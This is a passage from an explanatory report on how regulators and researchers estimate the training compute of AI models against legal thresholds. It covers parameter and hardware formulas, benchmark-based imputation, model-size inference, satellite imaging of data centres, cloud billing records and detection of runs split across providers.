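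DeepSeek's next large model is closer to the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and processed 33 trillion tokens in pre-training. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold, but it omits attention and post-training. The company trained the model on texts of up to a million tokens, though with a design that reduces the compute attention needs. In post-training, it trained separate specialist models and then used them to teach a single final one. Some of that work may be exempt under the Commission's counting rules, but the omitted compute would only have to add just over 3% to reach the threshold. V4-Pro is therefore probably above 10^25 FLOP, even though the formula puts it below.

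### Which formula a regulator should prefer

Epoch AI prefers the architecture formula when it has enough information, because it usually has to guess utilisation to use the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula for regulation. That formula works for any training method, including those in which the model makes many attempts at a problem for each update, and it reveals less about the model's design and data, which companies guard closely.

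Much of this disagreement arises because Epoch AI works from public information, while a regulator can demand utilisation records. But the hardware formula becomes less reliable with each exemption in the law. Chip logs do not record what the work was for, so an auditor cannot use them to separate the operations that count from those that do not. Erben and colleagues recognise this and advise regulators to avoid exempting particular techniques, but the Commission later exempted several. Under its rules, an auditor will often need to apply the architecture formula to each stage of training and use the hardware total as an overall check.

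The hardware formula also misses work done on someone else's chips, for example when a developer pays to generate training data with another company's model. The logs are unwieldy because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run, which are easier to handle but also easier to adjust.

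### The 30% margin

The Commission lets providers use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". This margin allows for uncertainty, particularly when a provider has to estimate the compute before training ends.

For a run reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a 30% error means the true figure could be between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. A provider can therefore follow the guidelines and report a number below the 10^25 threshold for a run that was 17% above it. The true figure is certain to be below the threshold only if the reported one is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and certain to be above it only if the reported one is above about 1.43 × 10^25. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 falls well within the range between these values, where the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

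The margin describes how accurate an estimate has to be. It does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a provider that knows its run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP cannot report 9.3 × 10^24 and call the difference measurement error. Proving what the provider knew is difficult, because the standard is the provider's own judgement and a company can reach a number 20% too low through several defensible choices, such as leaving out attention and rounding down the token count. An auditor's best evidence would be the assumptions that the provider has to document, especially if they differ from those in its internal planning documents.

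The margin is also too small for an auditor to check without good utilisation records. If utilisation is known only to be between 20 and 60%, the auditor's estimate could be off by a factor of 1.75 in either direction, so an estimate of 9 × 10^24 would be compatible with anything from about 5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. How far above the threshold an estimate should be before the regulator acts is a separate decision.

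### Checking one formula against the other

Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator ask for both estimates and compare them. They write that estimates made honestly can differ by up to a factor of 2, while a difference of more than a factor of 10 would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also ask for the inputs used in each estimate, and calculate a third estimate from the electricity used in training.

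The evidence for the factor of 2 is fairly thin. It comes from Epoch AI's older guide, which compared the two methods on a few models and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues add a comparison of models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and again found similar results. Both samples contain only developers that published their records, who had little reason to falsify them and may keep better records than others. If the auditor uses 40% of the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek-V3 has a ratio of 2.4, which exceeds the limit.

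A tenfold gap can also have an innocent explanation. The Commission's guidelines estimate that an unnamed one-billion-parameter language model, "Model H", used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation. The architecture formula would give the same answer only if the model had trained on more than 100 trillion tokens, about three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. *UberWeb* gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Llama-3.2-1B, a model of the same size trained on 9 trillion tokens. If Model H used a similar amount of data, the two methods differ twelvefold. Utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the hours may have included other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. Neither would be a violation, so a gap of this size is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation.

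The violations that matter most produce much smaller gaps between the two estimates. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP needs to hide only a little over half of it to report 9 × 10^24. If it falsified its token count and left its hardware records alone, the estimates would differ by a factor of 2.2, which is barely more than they can differ when a company reports honestly.

A more careful company would falsify both sets of records. If its model had 100 billion active parameters and processed 33 trillion tokens over 14 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation, the company could report 15 trillion tokens and 6.3 million hours. Both formulas would then give 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cross-check would show no discrepancy. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect this kind of fraud.

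The company may not even need to understate its hours, a lie that a cloud provider's bills might expose. It could report all 14 million hours and claim a utilisation of 18%, which again gives 9 × 10^24. That utilisation is poor for a 16-bit run, but inefficient runs do happen. And if the company calculates utilisation from the false token count, as the standard definition allows, the two estimates agree automatically, because the second is just the first rearranged. An auditor should therefore ask for the measurements behind the utilisation figure, such as the duration and token count of each training step, and compare them with records that the training team did not produce.

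## Estimating compute when the developer discloses nothing

Developers of closed models rarely publish a model's size, the amount of training data or the hardware they used. An outsider has to guess these inputs from other clues or work backwards from the model's performance. A regulator could use the same methods to decide which companies to question, or to judge a declared figure before seeing any records. The most detailed public method comes from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models.

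### Partial clues and confidence classes

Even when a developer is secretive, some information about training usually becomes public. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the main evidence is leaked data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that these data suggest about 25,000 A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. At 20 to 60% utilisation, those chips would have performed between 1.2 × 10^25 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

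Some clues give an estimate close to a threshold. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for its previous model, which scored worse, so Epoch AI assumed the new one had used at least as much and listed it at 10^25. That assumption is reasonable for a database, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation, because developers often improve on an old model with less compute.

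Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence classes, which it defines as 90% error bands:

| Class | Error band | What earns it | Range around an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reported the figures, or only a minor assumption is missing, such as utilisation within 30–50% | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | A more important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format on an unusual run | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
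| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs, such as training time and hardware | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 |

The documentation's example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4. Its band runs from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the American ones. Most of that width allows for the leak being wrong, and only a small part comes from uncertainty about utilisation. Elsewhere, Epoch AI labels the same estimate "low-precision", a step above speculative, so the classes involve some judgement. Each label also reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain, so the compute figure may be better than its label.

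### Imputing compute from benchmark scores

When there are too few clues about the training itself, Epoch AI imputes the compute, or fills in the missing value, from scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score is indirect evidence of compute.

Epoch AI first collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute it already knows. For each benchmark, it then fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) of score against compute. A simple version is:

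S = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here S is the score, x is the logarithm of compute to base 10, g is the score a model would get by guessing, m is the midpoint of the curve and k is its steepness. To estimate an unknown model's compute, Epoch AI finds the compute at which each benchmark's curve reaches the model's score, and takes the median. It then considers any other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

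Small differences in benchmark score produce large differences in estimated compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the curve passes through 50% at 10^25 FLOP. A model that scores 56% would appear to have used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a three-point difference due to chance would change that estimate by a factor of 1.8. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is almost useless for estimating compute, because the curve flattens near the top. If guessing scores 25% and the curve rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its middle, the difference between 97% and 98% corresponds to a factor of 4.5 in compute.

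Epoch AI measured the error with leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed a model of known compute from the data, refitted the curves and compared the new estimate with the known value. It also did this with the whole Llama 3 family removed at once.

| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
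| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest model | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, based on only seven estimates. Two of the five models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP had estimates above that threshold, so a regulator that flagged every estimate over it would have wrongly flagged both. The regulator would not have missed any model above the threshold, but there was only one, and its training compute was almost four times the threshold.

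### Efficient models look too large and weak ones too small

The cross-validation measures how far estimates scatter when the held-out model resembles the others. It provides little information about the error for newer or unusual models, whose estimates are likely to be biased.

Developers keep getting better performance from the same compute by improving their data, model designs and training methods. An auditor who relies on a curve fitted to older models attributes all of this improvement to compute. This bias produces type-I errors, in which the auditor flags a company that complied. In the example above, a company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP would normally score about 49%. If better training methods added seven points, the auditor would estimate 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly flag the company.

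Distillation has the same effect. The smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability, but under the Commission's rules the compute that trained the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller one's total. The smaller model can therefore be well below the threshold and still perform like a model above it.

Many people doubted DeepSeek's compute figures for DeepSeek-V3 because the model clearly outperformed Llama 3 70B, which was trained with about twice the compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no evidence of under-reporting. The reported model size, data and chip-hours were consistent with each other, and improvements in the model's design could explain its performance.

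The size of the bias depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which is disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year, while a more common estimate is about threefold. A curve a year out of date would therefore overestimate a new model's compute sixtyfold on the first estimate and about threefold on the second. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month among open models of a given size. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, six months of that drift would make a model look as if it had used ten times its real compute. Some of the gain may come from training on more data, which does use more compute, so tenfold is probably an upper limit.

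Epoch AI tries to limit the bias by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and its scores would probably have given too high an estimate. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Reasoning models make it harder to infer training compute from a model's performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks although it probably used less training compute. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. An auditor who used the two models' scores to rank their training compute would probably have put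 them in the wrong order.

An audit can also underestimate compute. If a developer uses poor data or makes bad design choices, the model scores like one trained with less compute, and the audit may clear a run that was over the threshold (a type II error). Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most leading models of its time but did not clearly outperform the best of them. A company could also cause this error deliberately by releasing a weakened version of its model, although it would then have a worse product to sell.

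Epoch AI imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 from its benchmark scores, which may be a large underestimate. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and the 16-bit peak rate, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the imputed figure. This whole range is above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold California and New York later adopted, while the imputed figure is below it. The hardware figures are themselves estimates, and OpenAI may have used some of the chips for other work, but Epoch AI considered the evidence about the cluster better than the evidence about the operation count.

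### An estimate that met a later disclosure

Companies that keep their training compute secret seldom reveal it later, so outsiders rarely find out how wrong their estimates were. DeepSeek-R1 is a partial exception. DeepSeek made this reasoning model by further training DeepSeek-V3, and at first it did not say how much compute the extra training had used.

Epoch AI reconstructed the first phase of reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's paper. Charts in the paper implied about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI used the figures from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 and 64. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, the phase would have taken 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure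 of 8 is higher than usual because DeepSeek's form of attention makes generating text take more compute. Epoch AI put the whole cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million and thought this estimate equally likely to be too high or too low.

DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the dollar estimate was too high by a factor of 3.4. The run used 512 H800 chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

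The error in the operation count may have been larger. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch AI assumed, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours. If the chips worked as fast as they had in V3's pre-training, they would have performed about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and fewer if reinforcement learning used them less efficiently. Epoch AI had warned that the borrowed numbers were its main source of uncertainty. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so adding either figure for R1 leaves the total well below the European threshold of 10^25.

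### Inferring a model's size from speed, price and answers

A model's size is one input to the architecture formula, and several researchers have tried to infer it from what any paying customer can observe.

Output speed is one clue to a model's size, because larger models take longer to produce each token. Epoch AI found that serving speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count. A model that runs at half the speed of another would then have about four times the parameters, so a twofold error in interpreting the speed would become roughly a fourfold error in the size estimate. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) also points out that a provider may accept slower output to serve a model more cheaply, which would make the model look larger than it is.

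Prices are even less reliable, since they include a profit margin the auditor cannot see. When DeepSeek-R1 came out, it cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1, which performed about as well, cost $60. Epoch AI attributes most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's margin. An auditor who assumed that price was proportional to size would have concluded that o1 was 27 times as large as R1.

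Two studies from 2026 use the model's answers instead. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tests how well a model has memorised 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Each test gives the model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word. Larger models remember more. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in training data should matter little. On 19 dense models of known size, every held-out estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

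The method works much less well for mixture-of-experts models, for which Nikolić offers only a lower bound, obtained partly by halving the estimate. All 16 bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For one model with 176 billion parameters, the estimate before halving was 302 billion, so the halving was necessary. Nikolić also does not claim that the method works against a developer that tries to defeat it, for example by training the model to forget famous books.

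Li tests models on obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model cannot work these facts out by reasoning, so it has to store them, and storage takes parameters. Li fitted a line to 93 open models and found that the share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. In cross-validation, the median error in estimated size was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% error band was a factor of 3.2.

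Those figures apply to models within the range of the data, and most of the closed models of interest may be at the edge of that range or beyond it. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturgeon and Chan found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that several other scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Many of these scoring rules fitted the open models about equally well, so a good fit to open models did not rule out a sixfold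 error on closed ones.

Li's method also underestimates the size of cautious models, because it scores "I don't know" as a missing fact. Its estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. A developer could therefore make its model look smaller by training it to refuse more often.

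General gains in training efficiency seem to have little effect on Li's test. At a given size, newer models did no better on obscure facts than older ones, and this result held in all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks. The test should therefore avoid the bias that makes efficient models look too large on ordinary benchmarks.

Li's method estimates total parameters, but the architecture formula needs active parameters. The active share ranges from about 3% in Trinity Large to 16% in one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, so a guess in the middle could be off by a factor of 2.3. The auditor also needs the number of training tokens. If that number were known to within a factor of two, and the errors were independent, the training compute estimate would be uncertain by a factor of about 4.9. The estimate would still leave out reinforcement learning, which can use a great deal of compute without adding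 many facts.

### Searching for models above the threshold

An auditor first has to identify which models to examine. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading developers, top scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips to train such a model: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It examined other developers more briefly. To catch lesser-known developers, it looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. For Chinese developers, it used local leaderboards and a lower bar, set by models known to be just under 10^25 FLOP.

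The search found 33 models above the threshold, the newest from mid-2025. Epoch AI describes nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate and are on the list because of the models' performance and the developers' resources. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it.

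Video models were particularly difficult to estimate because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It put OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 above the threshold because users preferred their videos and the companies had more chips. This is weak evidence. For Sora Turbo, a later version, Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, with the threshold in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

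The list is now well out of date, and the number of models to check is growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower European threshold by the end of 2028.

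A search that relies on high scores is likely to miss an obscure company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model. Imputation would miss it too, so it cannot serve as a backstop. The search can also miss specialised models that nobody enters on general leaderboards. Epoch AI looked for audio, biology and game-playing models trained with this much compute but found none that developers had made public.

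Estimates can also miss further training of an existing model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because otherwise it would have to track a very large number of variants. If a company trained a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, an estimate for the base model alone would miss that the total had passed 10^25.

Epoch AI's database covers only publicly known models, and Epoch AI adds them some time after training ends. It considers the largest models likely to become public, which is plausible for companies that need customers. But if a company trains a model and uses it only internally, outsiders have no scores, prices or answers from which to estimate its compute.

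## Inferring compute from chips, buildings, electricity and cloud records

A company can hide a model more easily than the data center where it was trained. Large training runs need thousands of chips, and the chips need electrical and cooling equipment that is often visible from above. An auditor can use this equipment to estimate how many operations a site could have performed. The estimate gives an upper limit on the size of any training run there, even if the company never released the model.

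### What satellite images show

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The fans are easiest to count in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Construction is easier to follow because it changes a large area in a predictable order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages, from land clearing through foundations, steel frame and roof to cooling equipment and substations. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computers the building will hold.

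The report used these stages to check announcements by Khazna, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also said in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it did not expect to complete the first phase until December 2026.

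It is harder to tell whether a finished building is operating. In *Huawei Horinger*, a page about a Chinese data centre, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in an image. In March 2026 one building had vapour above it. Another had new cooling towers but also a crane overhead and no vapour, so Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until May, when its fans were moving. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that infrared images can also help, because a working data centre stays at a fairly steady temperature all day. None of these signs shows what the chips are computing.

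### From cooling units to power capacity

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

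IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), compared with about 212 MW calculated from the cooling-water flow listed in a permit.

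Most estimates are less accurate. The product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. Further analysis suggested that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, 90% of estimates would fall within a factor of about 1.5. But Epoch AI tuned the model using some of the same reference figures, so its errors on unfamiliar designs may be larger.

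A Federation of American Scientists report gives a wider range for the power of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis built by the AI company xAI: roughly 200 to 500 MW by Epoch AI's calculations, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The report also uses a simpler method. One substation at the site was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so it probably had the same capacity, and the utility's plans for a further 150 MW supported this. The method worked well, but it depended on the utility having published a figure for the neighbouring substation.

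Several sources together give a better estimate than one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

Floor area is a poorer substitute. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found an average of about 1,625 watts per square metre. But AI chips are packed densely, so a 10 MW AI site can fit into about 2,000 square metres (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). An auditor who applied the average to that site would estimate 3.3 MW, about a third of the true figure.

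### From power to training compute

The next step is to convert power into a number of chips. Epoch AI uses this relationship in its database of models:

Facility power = building overhead × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

The building overhead covers cooling and other power that never reaches the computers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. The server overhead covers processors, memory and other parts that support the AI chips. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips use 5.6 kilowatts at 700 watts each, so this overhead is 1.82.

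For a site with 100 MW of facility power:

Number of chips = 100,000,000 ÷ (1.08 × 1.82 × 700) ≈ 72,700 H100s

At their 16-bit peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, these chips could perform 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A real run has lower utilisation and may use only part of the site. The table gives the compute of one 90-day run under different assumptions about both. The utilisation values cover Epoch AI's usual range for large runs, but the shares of the site are illustrative.

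| Utilisation | 25% of the site | 50% of the site | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low (30%)** | 4.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| **Middle (40%)** | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| **High (50%)** | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

All nine values are above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an auditor who knew that such a run had taken place would not need a more precise estimate to apply European law. Four are below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and five are above it.

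Uncertainty about the share of the site contributes most to the error in the total. Suppose the 90% error bands for power, utilisation and share are independent, and the band for power is a factor of 1.54. The total then has an error band of about a factor of 2.4. Knowing the site's power exactly would reduce this only to 2.1, while knowing the share exactly would reduce it to 1.65. Better images would therefore reduce the error less than a reliable account of who used the chips.

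The overheads are also uncertain. The 1.08 is an average over time for a very efficient operator, but satellite images reveal peak capacity, which has to be enough for the hottest days. Epoch AI therefore uses a building overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, and adds a factor of 1.14 for computing equipment outside the AI servers. With these factors, the same 100 MW would support about 57,000 H100s at one of the largest cloud companies or 49,000 elsewhere, instead of 72,700. Either number would lower the middle estimate from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to below the American threshold.

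The example also assumes that the auditor knows the run lasted 90 days. Images can show roughly when a building began operating, but not when a particular run started or stopped.

### What cloud providers can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose records are much more precise than a satellite image. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes what these companies already collect. Billing records list the type and number of chips a customer reserved and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly alter these records. The companies also have data on the power use of each cluster, or group of linked computers, and the traffic between its machines. Some also record how busy each chip is. Cloud companies normally can't see a customer's code or data, so they don't know what model the customer is training.

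Cloud records support two kinds of estimate. A theoretical compute budget applies the hardware formula to the rented chips, with an assumed utilisation. An empirical budget replaces that assumption with measurements, such as how active each chip's processing units were. Heim and colleagues think the empirical method could be very precise, but it may also count operations unrelated to the training run being audited.

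A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days and runs them at 40% utilisation gets about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It could have used this to train one model above the European threshold, to train three models with 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP each, or to train one small model and then spend weeks answering users' questions. The bill would be the same in each case. It gives an upper bound on the customer's largest run at that provider, which can help show that a company stayed below the threshold but is weak evidence that it exceeded it.

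The bound's accuracy depends on the assumed utilisation. A customer estimated to have a budget of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation would appear to be below the European threshold. If its chips actually achieved 50%, they could have performed 1.06 × 10^25. To avoid wrongly clearing such a customer, an auditor should use the highest plausible utilisation.

A mistake in the conversion can also cause a regulator to overlook customers it should examine. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the chip's 16-bit peak rate, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation. If a regulator asked cloud companies to report only customers with at least 60,000 chips, it would miss anyone who used 40,000 for the same period.

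Erben and colleagues see legal obstacles to using cloud records in Europe. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' cooperation or have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. They note that the records are less valuable as independent evidence when the developer and the cloud provider are closely linked or belong to the same company.

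### Runs divided among providers

The compute used in a training run is harder to total when the run is split among several providers, because each provider has records of only its own part. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could still detect such runs if the providers shared information. "Compute structuring" means splitting or altering computing work to avoid regulation, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

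One proposed method has two steps. First, each cloud provider checks the number of operations in a job, the rate at which it performs them and the speed of the connections between machines, and flags any job that might be training. The limit for operations is well below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26, so that providers also flag parts of a larger run. Second, a program combines each customer's flagged jobs across providers, adding up jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The regulator inspects the customer if the total exceeds the threshold, or if the combined rate is high enough to train a leading model within a few years.

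Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer malicious runs. Under the European threshold, a company that trained five unrelated models one after another, each with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would reach a combined 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and face an inspection even though it had complied. They think such unnecessary inspections are tolerable because few companies can afford to train leading models.

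Seferis and Fist's case for feasibility assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support the largest runs, that all of them verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this sharing is only partly in place and that agreement between countries is the main difficulty. They did not test the method on real cloud records. They say it would fail if developers could train parts of a leading model almost independently, with very little communication between the parts. They doubt that this would work at full scale, but the experiments they cite on training with reduced communication used only 32 chips and provide little evidence either way.

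### Unknown sites, misjudged capacity and misjudged use

An auditor who doesn't know that a site exists will miss any violation there, which is a type-II error. Even well-funded researchers are far from solving this problem. When Epoch AI launched its public database of large data centres in November 2025, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the database prioritises large, recent sites.

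Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 MW, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s, unless someone is trying to hide them. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW and are rare on small commercial buildings, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest ones.

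The 10 MW limit comes from one image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. It found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres without already knowing where to look. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, so a search could also produce false leads.

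Even a 10 MW detection limit would be too high for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reach that threshold in about a month, and 1,000 reach it in less than ten months. A company could therefore exceed it at a site that satellites would probably miss.

Chip sales offer another way to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million would be enough for the month-long run above. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also suggest examining the records of companies that supply other data centre equipment. They note that whistleblowers, or tracking of chips from factory to owner, could reveal even small clusters.

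Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep a map of large clusters and require owners to report them. They base this on a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which covered clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size passes the European threshold in three days, so Europe would need a much lower reporting limit.

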